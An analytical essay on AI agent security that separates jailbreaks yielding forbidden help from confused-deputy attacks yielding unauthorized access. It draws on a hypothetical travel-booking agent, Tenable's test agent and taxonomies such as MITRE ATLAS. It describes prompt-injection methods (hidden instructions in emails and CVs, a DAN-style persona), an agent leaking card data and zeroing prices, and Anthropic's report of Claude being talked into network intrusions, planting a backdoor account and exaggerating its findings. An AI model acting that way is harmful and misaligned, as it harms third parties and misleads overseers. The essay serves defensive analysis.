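# AI agent jailbreaks: forbidden help versus unauthorized access

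## Agents, permissions and refusals

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions, such as looking up or changing a record, running a program or sending a message. A plain chatbot can only return text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the mechanism as a loop in which software prompts the model, picks a tool call out of its output, runs it, and puts the result into the model's next prompt.

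A travel company might run a support agent in a chat window on its website. When a customer asks to move a return flight to Thursday, the software around the model puts the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) before the customer's message and sends both to the model. The model outputs a request to fetch the booking. The software runs that request against the bookings database, adds the record to the prompt, and calls the model again. The model then outputs an edit to the record, followed by a confirmation for the customer. The agent's second tool is a code sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run short programs, for example to tidy up a tour organiser's passenger list or compare fares. The sandbox has an internet connection for fetching timetables, but it holds no passwords for the company's systems or anyone else's.

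Agents like this are easy to build. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build them without programming. Tenable, a security company, used it to build a test agent, which it describes in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). The agent could create, fetch and edit reservations and look up the price of extras such as a spa day. It worked on a file of invented customers and card numbers.

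### Who controls what

The vendor is the company that trains the model and sets the policy on what the model may help with. If the vendor also hosts the model, it can screen traffic and ban users who abuse the model.

The deployer is the organisation that runs an agent built on the model and gives it credentials and data. In the example, this is the travel company. The deployer writes the system prompt, chooses the tools, and decides which database account the agent uses and what that account can access. It usually cannot retrain the model, and the vendor usually cannot change the travel company's database settings.

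The user is the customer in the chat window, who controls only their own messages and uploads. A third party is anyone else whose systems or data the agent's actions affect, such as an airline whose website the sandbox can reach or another customer whose card number is in the bookings table. Neither the airline nor the other customer has any say over how the agent works.

Outsiders have one way in, which is to write something the agent will later read. A hotel's web page or a confirmation email ends up in the model's prompt alongside the company's instructions. NIST lists the ability to alter such material as a separate attacker capability, which it calls "resource control".

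### Two kinds of limit

A permission is a right to use a resource. Someone grants it to an identity, and software outside the model enforces it. The travel company creates a database account for the agent and allows that account to read and edit bookings, but not delete them. When a query arrives, the database checks whether the account is allowed to perform that operation, then runs or rejects the query. The customer's phrasing doesn't affect this check because it isn't sent to the database.

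Refusals depend on how a request is phrased. A refusal is the model's own answer that it will not help, and it comes mostly from training, in which the vendor tunes the model on example answers and human ratings until it declines certain requests. Suppose a customer asks the travel agent for a working piece of ransomware. The agent is permitted to write and run programs in its sandbox, so only the model's refusal or a classifier could stop the request. A classifier is a separate, smaller model that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. NIST considers classifiers a useful extra layer, but warns that attackers can fool them too and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

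Refusals and classifiers both judge content, and both can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through. A system administrator's harmless question about how to "kill" processes on a server may trigger a safety filter. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives this example in *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts. Willison also summarises *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had originally reported near-zero attack success, but most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who could keep adapting their attempts.

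Permissions and refusals can't replace each other. Permission to run code in a sandbox covers both code that compares fares and code that encrypts a stranger's files, so it can't block only the harmful use. A classifier given the request "show me booking 4022" would treat it as ordinary customer support, because the text doesn't indicate whose booking it is.

People most easily confuse the two in the system prompt. The travel company may well write there that the agent must discuss a booking only with the customer who made it. This instruction is only text in the model's input, and no software enforces it, though it reads like an access rule. According to SecurityBrief UK, Tenable's agent had a similar instruction to check who the customer was before it disclosed anything or changed a reservation. Tenable's researchers got the card details on reservations 23 to 25 with a plain request. Tenable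 had deliberately given the agent a tool that fetches one record at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to a single reservation, but the agent called the tool repeatedly. The right to edit reservations also covered the price field, so Tenable could cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

Tenable sells products for securing such agents and chose the loose permissions itself, so its test doesn't show how many real agents are this exposed. It does show how the exposure arises, which is that the agent's account could reach more than the company intended any one customer to reach, and only a few sentences of instructions were meant to keep customers from using that extra access.

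### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. NIST divides the manual techniques into two groups by the weakness they exploit. The first group exploits conflicts between the goals a model is trained on. For example, a model trained both to follow instructions and to avoid harm may produce harmful output if the user insists on a role-play or dictates how the answer must begin. The second group exploits the gap between the inputs a model can process and the narrower range its safety training covered. A model may be able to read a request in a rare language or a simple cipher but fail to refuse it because its safety training included nothing similar.

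Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions an AI application was given, often hidden in content it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the standard example. A recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This can work because a language model predicts what comes next from a single stretch of text, and nothing inside the model marks the recruiter's words as instructions and the candidate's as data. For the travel agent, the equivalent is a hotel email containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward recent bookings to an outside address. The customer who asks the agent to summarise that email has done nothing wrong and may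 be the one harmed.

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, planted instructions in files that a test agent had to read, and recorded unsafe behaviour in nine of the ten runs. The test used one undefended agent on one model, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against a well-built product.

Willison distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by target. Jailbreaking attacks the model's safety filters, while prompt injection attacks an application built on the model and requires that the application mix trusted instructions with untrusted text. He insists on the distinction because a filter trained on known jailbreaks may block a plea for grandmother's napalm recipe but let through a request to search the mailbox for sales figures and forward them to a stranger. The second request is harmlessly worded, but it is an attack because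 of who wrote it and where the figures go.

In a March 2024 post, he also argued that injection is far more serious than jailbreaking, because a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot. That was a fair description of chatbots, but it fits the travel agent less well because a jailbroken agent with a sandbox can both describe a harmful program and run it.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, as Willison himself says. Many safety rules are in the system prompt, so injected text can disable them, and a jailbreak technique can help injected text get past a filter. The terms are also used inconsistently, so an incident's label is weak evidence of what happened. NIST counts a jailbreak as one kind of attack by the system's own user, but also describes outsiders who use jailbreaks inside injected text. Microsoft treats indirect prompt injection as one of two basic families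 of jailbreak; in the other, users try to extend their own powers over the system. Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* called the Tenable test a jailbreak, although Tenable had described it as prompt injection.

### Privilege escalation in ordinary computing

Privilege escalation, a security term that long predates language models, means gaining more rights on a system than one was granted. OWASP's *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, part of a widely used guide to testing web applications, adds that the application should have prevented the gain and that the usual cause is a flaw in the application.

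Vertical escalation gives a user the rights of a more powerful account. In one of OWASP's examples, a website sends the browser a form with a hidden field that contains the user's role. The tester changes the value to "SysAdmin" and sends the form back. If the site accepts the new value without checking it, an ordinary user becomes an administrator.

In horizontal escalation, a user gains access to the data of someone with the same permissions, as when one customer of an online bank sees another customer's account. Often the user only has to change an order number in a request, because the site checks whether the order exists but not whose it is.

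Tenable's two results fit this scheme quite well. Reading the card details on other reservations is a horizontal gain. Setting the price of one's own holiday is closer to a vertical one, because normally only staff are allowed to set prices. In each case the tester compares what someone reached with what that person's account was supposed to reach, and the term can't be applied without that baseline.

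### The confused deputy

The Tenable agent leaked records without anyone stealing a password or breaking into the database. Security engineers call a program with this kind of failure a confused deputy, because someone who lacks a permission tricks the program into using its own on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

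Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file. The travel agent is in the same position:

1. The company gives the agent's database account the right to read every booking, because any customer might write in.
2. A customer with booking 4021 logs in. On the company's ordinary website this customer could open booking 4021 and no other.
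3. The customer asks the agent for booking 4022, perhaps adding that he or she is a colleague checking the system.
4. The model, which has the company's instructions and the customer's claim in one stretch of text, produces a request for booking 4022.
5. The database checks who is asking. The answer is the agent's account, which may read every booking, so the database returns the record.
6. The agent passes on the name, the itinerary and the card details.

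Every permission check in that sequence returned the correct result, but step 5 checked the agent's rights when it should have checked the customer's. If the agent had been required to present a token carrying only the customer's rights, which Goel calls on-behalf-of authentication, the database would have rejected the query however persuasive the customer was. Goel describes the same failure inside companies, where an employee asks the office agent for the contents of a code repository the employee can't access, and the agent fetches them with its own, broader credentials.

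Engineers can usually repair a conventional confused deputy. David C argues that a language model, by contrast, is "inherently confusable" because it has no firm boundary between instructions and data, and that designers should therefore use safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do.

Now suppose the customer leaves the bookings database alone and talks the agent into writing that ransomware in its sandbox and handing over the file. The agent was allowed to run programs, and the customer has seen nobody else's data, but the model has still done something its vendor forbids. People also call this privilege escalation. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) finds that the literature uses the phrase both for defeating a model's refusals and for steering how an agent uses permissions it already holds, which roughly correspond to forbidden help and unauthorized access.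 So when someone jailbreaks the travel agent, what has the attacker gained, and whose rule did the attacker break?

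## How to tell forbidden help from unauthorized access

### One phrase, several meanings

Security analysts often divide an intrusion into stages, usually including privilege escalation. Some researchers who adapted these schemes to AI models kept that stage and its name, and put jailbreaking in it.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on AI applications into seven stages. The first is prompt injection, in which the attacker gets text into the model's input. The second is jailbreaking, which the paper puts under "Privilege Escalation", and the later stages run from surveying the system to the final theft or damage. Brodt and colleagues concede that a model has no user accounts and no root (full administrator) access, so they redefine privilege as "the model's willingness to exercise capabilities it possesses but has been trained to withhold".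 They extend this to anything the application's system prompt forbids, and give cursing as an example of a withheld ability. By this definition, a customer escalates privileges both by getting the travel agent to swear and by talking it past its system prompt into disclosing a stranger's booking.

Their survey of 36 incidents and studies treats privilege escalation as a broad category. It includes ArtPrompt, in which researchers obtained harmful text by disguising their requests as pictures made of typed characters. It also includes EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email caused the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out company data. The privilege-escalation entry for EchoLeak is "Auto RAG mix", which presumably means that Copilot automatically retrieved the attacker's email along with the user's own documents. Copilot retrieves documents in its normal operation, so the attacker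 had no refusal to overcome at that point. The entry also affects the paper's main finding, that attacks now pass through more stages than they used to, because EchoLeak reaches four stages only if privilege escalation is counted.

McHugh proposes keeping the term "privilege escalation" but separating its meanings. In his scheme for recording attacks, it is a field with four possible values: null, alignment bypass, capability abuse, or both. Alignment bypass means defeating refusal training or system-prompt constraints when the model would otherwise decline. His example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known prompt that assigns the model a persona with no rules. Capability abuse means steering an agent into using permissions it already has, which doesn't require overcoming a refusal. He classes EchoLeak as primarily capability abuse because the attack relied on access that Copilot already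 had.

McHugh's field is a clear improvement, but it sorts attacks by how they work rather than by what the attacker gains. Suppose the travel company's system prompt lets customers see only their own bookings, and a customer uses role-play to get someone else's. An analyst following McHugh would record "both", since the customer defeated a system-prompt constraint and used the agent's database rights. But the customer gained only data, and the vendor has no objection to a support agent reading out a booking, so "both" in McHugh's field doesn't imply both forbidden help and unauthorized access. McHugh, who works for the security vendor Preamble, supports the scheme with worked examples but doesn't test whether two analysts would fill in the field the same way.

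*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research non-profit MITRE, lists "LLM Jailbreak" under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation in its July 2026 release. Each heading corresponds to one in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS still defines privilege escalation as gaining "higher-level permissions on a system or network", and its examples include root and administrator accounts. According to the jailbreak entry, also published separately as MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, jailbreaks that reveal information or generate harmful content belong under Defense Evasion, and those that get a model to invoke tools or perform actions belong under Privilege Escalation.

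MITRE's distinction between text and actions is close to the distinction between forbidden help and unauthorized access, but not the same. If the travel agent runs a customer's ransomware in its sandbox, the jailbreak belongs under Privilege Escalation because the agent used a tool, even though the customer gained no permission. If the agent reads out a stranger's passport number, the jailbreak could go under either heading, because the agent both called the bookings tool and revealed information. An ATLAS label on an incident report therefore isn't enough to tell whether someone gained forbidden help or unauthorized access.

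*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in yet another sense, to mean text from a file or web page that acquires the authority of user or system instructions.

### A formal definition

The most exact definition is in Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a paper that also tests a defence. They model an agent *a* as a function with two outputs: a set of actions T_a and a text reply r_a. An action, written τ, is either a tool call with its arguments or a message to another agent. A user's query q starts a series of system states S_0, S_1, …, S_n, which ends when no agent produces a new action. T_q is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil the query. Privilege escalation occurs if, in some state S_i, some agent produces an action outside that set:

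∃ S_i, a, τ_a ∈ T_a : τ_a ∉ T_q

To move a customer's flight to Thursday, an agent might need to fetch the booking, look up Thursday's flights and edit the record. Those actions make up T_q. If a hidden line in a hotel's email also makes the agent forward recent bookings to an outside address, the forwarding is not in T_q and counts as an escalation under the definition.

The arguments of a tool call matter too. Ji and colleagues give the example of a smart-home agent built on CaMeL, a design that fixes the order of tool calls before the model reads any outside text. The owner asks the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message, but an attacker has added a line to the message that substitutes a different ID. The agent reads the message and grants access as planned, but it lets in the attacker. A definition based only on which tools the agent used would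 miss this attack.

The formula has two gaps for someone judging a report. It leaves out text replies, so a model that writes ransomware in the chat window hasn't escalated anything. And T_q depends on what the query needs, which can differ from what the user is allowed to do. If a customer openly asks for booking 4022, fetching it is in T_q, so under the formula there is no escalation even if the booking belongs to someone else. But if the agent needlessly checks the weather while moving a flight, that lookup counts as escalation. Ji and colleagues do include malicious users among their attackers, and in their smart-home tests a guest tries to use door controls reserved for the owner. But in the test of direct prompt injection, they added the guest's text to a request from the owner, so the owner's intent still set the baseline.

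Unauthorized access needs a different baseline, which one could write as P_u, the set of actions the deployer permits for user u. An action τ_a is unauthorized if τ_a ∉ P_u. This test correctly classifies fetching a stranger's booking as unauthorized and checking the weather as authorized. For forbidden help, the vendor needs to draw up a separate list that covers text replies as well as actions.

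### Five questions

In practice nobody has either list in full, least of all an outside researcher. The following questions address the same distinction using facts that a report usually contains or the deployer can supply. A single report may describe several gains, so it is best to ask them about each one separately.

1. Whose rule did the attacker break? The vendor's rules are in its usage policy and mostly concern kinds of task. The deployer's access rules are in database permissions and account settings, and sometimes, as with Tenable's test agent, only in the system prompt. Where the rule is written therefore isn't decisive. "Discuss a booking only with the customer who made it" is an access rule even if it exists only as a sentence in a prompt, because it depends on who is asking. "Don't discuss competitors" may be the next line of the same prompt, and it protects nobody's data. A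 vendor's policy may also ban privacy violations in general terms, which would turn every data leak into forbidden help as well. To avoid counting one breach twice, ask whether the vendor would still object if the person had a right to the data. A vendor has no reason to object when an agent reads a passport number back to its holder, so a leak of that number to someone else is an access problem only.

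2. Who could have granted the attacker this gain? This question usually decides the matter. The travel company could give a new employee the right to read booking 4022 this afternoon, and the vendor couldn't, because it has no say over the company's database. With ransomware the positions are reversed. The company can't waive the vendor's policy for a customer, but the vendor could make an exception, for instance for security testers it has vetted. Sometimes neither of them can grant the thing. Only an airline can allow someone into the airline's computers, so getting into them through the travel agent's sandbox is unauthorized access to a third party's systems.

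3. Who bears the harm? Unauthorized access harms identifiable people or organisations, and the harm begins when the attacker opens the record or enters the system. Forbidden help tends to harm people whom nobody can name yet, and it may harm no one if the customer deletes the file. The answer is a useful check but can't decide the case alone, because both gains can end up harming the same victim. A customer might take the ransomware home and use it on the travel company a month later. What the customer gained from the agent was still help.

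4. Could another user do the same thing with permission? The traveller named on booking 4022 may see the passport number on it, and so may the company's support staff. The query and the output are identical, and only the person differs, which is typical of an access limit. By contrast, no ordinary customer may have the ransomware. A "yes" can mislead if the vendor allows vetted users more than others, so the next thing to find out is who makes the exception. If the vendor does, the limit still concerns help.

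5. Could the attacker have got the same thing from another model, or on their own machine? For ransomware code the answer may well be yes. MITRE notes that people share models with their safeguards removed in public registries, and Brodt and colleagues point out that the forbidden information in early chatbot jailbreaks was generally available elsewhere, so the model mostly made it more convenient to get. Another model can't supply the passport number on booking 4022, which is on the company's systems. Unless someone has already leaked the data, then, a "yes" all but rules out unauthorized access. A "no" is weaker evidence. If the jailbroken model is far more capable than anything freely available, an attacker may have no other source for its help, and it is still help.

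The questions about the rule and about who could have granted the gain determine whether a report describes forbidden help or unauthorized access. The other three help catch mistakes and provide facts needed later to judge how serious the report is.

### Four cases from the travel agent

Forbidden help and unauthorized access are independent, so a jailbroken agent can provide either, both or neither. This table gives one example of each combination, using the travel agent.

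| | No unauthorized access | Unauthorized access |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden help | An insult about the company | Another traveller's passport data |
| Forbidden help | Ransomware code | An attack from the sandbox on the company's network |

In the insult example, a customer coaxes the agent into writing a rude limerick about the company's refund policy, even though the company had instructed it to stay polite. A screenshot may embarrass the company, but the customer has seen no one else's data, and a vendor's policy would hardly deny people rude verse about refunds. Brodt and colleagues would call this privilege escalation, since they use cursing as an example. For a security team, it is a complaint about tone. A credible threat against a named person might breach the vendor's policy, and the case would then belong in the same cell as the ransomware.

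The ransomware breaks the vendor's policy, which the travel company can't waive, but the customer hasn't accessed anything belonging to the company or its other customers. Changing the permissions in the company's bookings database wouldn't have prevented this.

The customer who asks for booking 4022 and receives a stranger's passport number has used the agent as a confused deputy. Each step is ordinary customer support, and the vendor would not have objected if the right person had asked. The company could prevent the leak without changing the model by limiting the agent to the customer's own access rights.

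For the attack on the network, suppose the customer has the agent write a program that probes the travel company's computers for weaknesses and run it from the sandbox. The program finds a forgotten test server reachable from the internet, breaks in and copies its files. Writing the program is forbidden help if the vendor's policy denies this customer a working attack program even for use on the customer's own computer. The break-in is unauthorized access because only the travel company could have permitted it.

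Each half of that claim needs its own evidence. The conversation log may show that the agent wrote and launched an attack, but only the server's records, or files that could only have come from the server, can show that the attack got in. If the attack had failed, the customer would have gained forbidden help but no access. Real incidents can be much harder to classify than these four.

### Why a defeated refusal settles so little

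People who report a jailbreak tend to focus on how the model refused a request and then complied when they rephrased it. This is good evidence that a safeguard failed but poor evidence of unauthorized access, because defeating a refusal and gaining access can each happen without the other.

Tenable's researchers got card details from their test agent with a plain request. McHugh describes an authorized test on a company's account-management agents that worked similarly. The tester sent a message that posed as an internal task from a colleague running an approved diagnostic, and asked for a customer's record. The search condition in the message was true of every customer, so the database would match every record instead of one. McHugh classes the message as capability abuse. Its wording made an unusual query look like part of the job, and none of it resembled the dangerous content that refusal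 training covers. In the CaMeL case from Ji and colleagues, the agent carried out the task its owner had requested, but with one value changed.

Brodt and colleagues allow in their own scheme that the injection alone may be enough if the injected instructions ask for something the model would do anyway. They list no privilege escalation for three of their 36 incidents. One of these is HashJack, in which instructions hidden in a web address reached AI-equipped browsers. They still record phishing and data theft among its outcomes.

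Getting past a model's refusals also does not guarantee access. Even if a customer's jailbreak stops the travel agent's model from refusing anything, the database will still reject a request for booking 4022 as long as each query carries only the customer's own access rights.

A refusal matters for access when it is the only obstacle. If a deployer relies on the system prompt to keep customers' data separate, an attacker may need role-play or a false identity to get at another customer's. The jailbreak is still a means of gaining access, and the deployer could make it useless by adding a proper permission check.

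### The case for keeping one term

Brodt and colleagues have a serious argument for calling all of this privilege escalation. In a long attack, jailbreaking does the job that privilege escalation does in a conventional one. The attacker has a foothold, something blocks the next move, and the jailbreak removes the block. An attacker trying to steal someone's email doesn't care whether the block was a refusal or a file permission. They also present their seven stages as a tool for structured thinking, not a strict classification, and accept that attackers may skip or merge stages.

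One could go further and argue that, in an agent with broad database rights and no checks on individual customers, the model's compliance with its instructions is in effect the access control. Anyone who gets the model to break those instructions can read everything, much as an intruder with an administrator's password can. The term "privilege escalation" has also never been limited to obtaining a more powerful account. Ji and colleagues give the example of Android phones, where an app without permission to see the phone's location can get it by exploiting the system settings app, which has permission. Security researchers call this privilege escalation even though the first app's own permissions never change. Using the same term for jailbreaks also has a practical advantage, because it brings them to the attention of security teams who might otherwise dismiss them as a problem of rude chatbots.

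Most of this argument supports using the term for unauthorized access through an agent, where it fits well. The Android app ends up with location data that the phone's owner never allowed it to have, just as the customer ends up reading a stranger's booking. The comparison doesn't hold for the customer with the ransomware, who has not acquired any right, or the effect of any right, over anyone's system. A model produced something its vendor had tried to prevent, which can be fully described without mentioning permissions. The two gains remain distinct even where the model's compliance is the only access control. In that case, the deployer has used an instruction where it needed a permission check, and the data the attacker reached shows that the gain was access.

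The people who receive a report need to know which kind of block failed, even if the attacker didn't care. A support manager who reads "privilege escalation in our booking agent" will want to know whether to warn customers that their data has leaked. Customers don't need that warning if the agent produced ransomware code, but they may need it quickly if it disclosed passport numbers. Analysts who record forbidden help and unauthorized access separately can still combine them later to count jailbreaks or trace an attack from start to finish. If they used a single label, they would have to go back to the original logs to separate the two.

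A drawback of keeping them separate is that outside researchers often can't confirm unauthorized access. They can usually recognise forbidden help from the output, but to recognise unauthorized access they need to know what the account was supposed to reach, and often only the deployer knows that. A researcher who sees an unfamiliar booking may be looking at a stranger's trip or at invented test data. An accurate report would describe the booking as a record the agent returned that the researcher doesn't recognise, and would include the account used and the exact request so that the deployer can check whether the account was allowed to access that record.

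## Attacks that involve both, and cases that are hard to place

### Forbidden help used against third parties

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

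The operators wrote software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and breaking in. The operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. They also decided when Claude could use stolen passwords and which data to take.

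The five questions make it fairly easy to separate the forbidden help in this campaign from the unauthorized access. Anthropic's policy forbade the help, whether or not a given attack succeeded. Only the targets could authorize access to their networks, so each successful intrusion was also unauthorized access to a third party's systems. The operators ran Claude Code themselves, with no deployer like the travel company in between, and connected it to their own tools, so the agent had exactly the permissions they wanted it to have. The confused deputy in Anthropic's example is the victim's server, where Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw. This kind of flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests that the outsider couldn't send directly.

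Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. It also improved its classifiers. These steps could stop the group from getting more help from Claude, but they couldn't remove the group from a network it had already entered. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude created a backdoor account for getting back in later, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. The victim had to delete that account and change the stolen passwords itself.

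Anthropic is the only source for these details. It named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that outside investigators could check. Its figure that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work is an estimate based on the speed and volume of requests. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, so "largely executed without human intervention" is a generous description. Anthropic also sells AI, and the same report recommends that defenders use it. But Anthropic admitted that its safeguards missed the campaign at first and that Claude often exaggerated, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as critical discoveries.

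How much of the work Claude did doesn't affect the classification. Claude's exaggerations are another reason not to accept an agent's log as proof of access until the target has checked its own records.

### Capability that depends on who is asking

GTG-1002's operators only had to say that they were security testers. Vendors now check such claims before they give people their strongest cyber capabilities.

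In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has been available for general use except during a suspension soon after launch, and its classifiers route cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to approved organisations. In a later post on its classifiers, Anthropic wrote that developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can be legitimate or harmful, depending on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

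Since October 2026, Anthropic has had a single three-tier programme for approved users (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The OpenAI rows in this table follow the rules on OpenAI's help pages in November 2026.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
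| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same, plus authorized penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorized tests of high-risk systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models |
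| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Advanced authorized testing, with fewer refusals on more models and access to specialised cyber models |

What the same model will do depends heavily on the user's access tier. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multistage attacks, with five attempts at each. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. That is practically the same as the 67.6% success rate that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model without any safeguards. These are Anthropic's own results, and they measure what each tier permits, not how well the safeguards resist a jailbreak.

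OpenAI uses approvals to control both what its models refuse and who can use them. On general models such as GPT-6 Sol, approval reduces refusals. The specialised cyber models require Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber also requires a separate approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's figures for a set of sensitive requests, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing logins. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue approval, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. For these requests, access to the specialised model mattered much more than Blue approval on the general one.

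Software outside the model checks these approvals. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants to OpenAI must show government ID and have a physical security key on their account. Organisations that connect through OpenAI's API must use a key from an approved project, and for GPT-6 Cyber OpenAI also checks the network address. Under OpenAI's contract terms, customers may not share these credentials with outsiders and must report suspected misuse immediately.

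### Does gating merge the two gains?

Suppose a thief steals the login of a security firm with access to Mythos 5 and uses the model to get a working exploit. Suppose also that someone with an ordinary Fable 5 account gets the same exploit by jailbreaking that model. The theft is clearly unauthorized access. If the jailbreak is too, it becomes harder to distinguish forbidden help from unauthorized access.

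There is a good argument that the jailbreak counts as unauthorized access. Anthropic gave the firm permission to use Mythos, and software outside the model checks for it. The jailbreaker lacks that permission but gets what it provides, much like OWASP's tester who edits a form field and becomes an administrator. Another user could have got the exploit with permission, which is typical of an access limit. On this view, as vendors reserve more help for approved users, more cases of forbidden help will count as unauthorized access.

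I think the difference is roughly that only the thief violates an access right that software outside the model checks, but two cases don't fit. Fable's classifiers are also software outside the model, so the jailbreaker defeats an outside check too. And a customer who persuaded Tenable's agent to reveal a stranger's card number clearly gained unauthorized access without defeating any outside check.

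A jailbreaker and a thief who uses a firm's stolen login exploit different errors and obtain different things. When the jailbreaker logs in, the vendor's software identifies the account correctly and applies the standard safeguards. The error comes later, when a classifier misjudges a request. The jailbreaker obtains newly written code from a model that he or she was allowed to use, but sees nobody else's data and still has an ordinary account, so the classifiers will screen the next request too. When the thief logs in, the software mistakes the thief for the firm. Every later request then runs with the cyber safeguards lifted, without any special prompting, until someone cancels the login. The thief may also be able to read the firm's earlier work, which could include unrepaired flaws.

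The thief has gained both forbidden help and unauthorized access, while the jailbreaker has gained only forbidden help. The exploit is equally dangerous in either case, but the two attacks need different fixes. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Cancelling logins would not have helped, because nobody had stolen one. A better classifier on Fable wouldn't affect a thief who was using Mythos. Similarly, OpenAI's physical security keys make accounts harder to steal but don't stop jailbreak prompts.

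This reply weakens as jailbreaks get broader. Someone with a reliable universal jailbreak, one technique that unlocks a class of forbidden tasks, could do nearly everything with the model that the thief could. The remaining difference would be the stolen account and whatever it exposed. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although it had said at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The Amazon technique fell well short, since weaker public models could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, no jailbreaker yet gets the same help as a Mythos user, but the possibility is not far-fetched.

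The objection does hold for an arrangement that OpenAI prohibits. Suppose the travel company's security staff have Daybreak Red, and someone mistakenly turns it on for the customer-support agent as well. A customer who asks the agent for an exploit might get one without a jailbreak. OpenAI's software would correctly check the company's approval, but the agent would then use that approval for a customer who had none. This is a confused deputy, except that the right it misuses came from the vendor. The customer has gained forbidden help through someone else's access rights, so an analyst should record both the forbidden help and the misuse of access. The travel company can fix this by turning Daybreak off for that agent.

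The gate could also have an ordinary software flaw. Developers who use OpenAI's models select their Daybreak tier in a field of each request, and OpenAI checks whether the project has approval. If a programming error made the server skip this check, any customer could gain a higher tier by changing the field. That would be privilege escalation in OWASP's original sense, without a jailbreak.

Approved users can also misuse their own accounts. A tester who attacks a company that never agreed to a test gets help that the vendor's policy denies for that purpose, without stealing a login and possibly without a jailbreak. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The same duty to report in OpenAI's contract terms covers both this misuse and stolen credentials. That makes sense for OpenAI, which wants to hear about both, but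 the tester's firm still has to find out whether someone stole a login or an employee misused their own.

### A refund limit written only in the prompt

Suppose the travel company's system prompt tells the agent to refund at most $100 and pass larger requests to staff, but the refund tool accepts any amount up to the price of the booking. A customer with a $600 ticket claims that a manager has approved a full refund, and the agent pays it.

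The vendor has little to do with this case. It wouldn't object to a $600 refund for someone who was owed one, and Anthropic lists fraud without malware or other cyber context as out of scope for its cyber classifiers. The company lost the money and has to respond. It is less clear whether the customer exceeded anyone's authority or merely got the agent to ignore its instructions.

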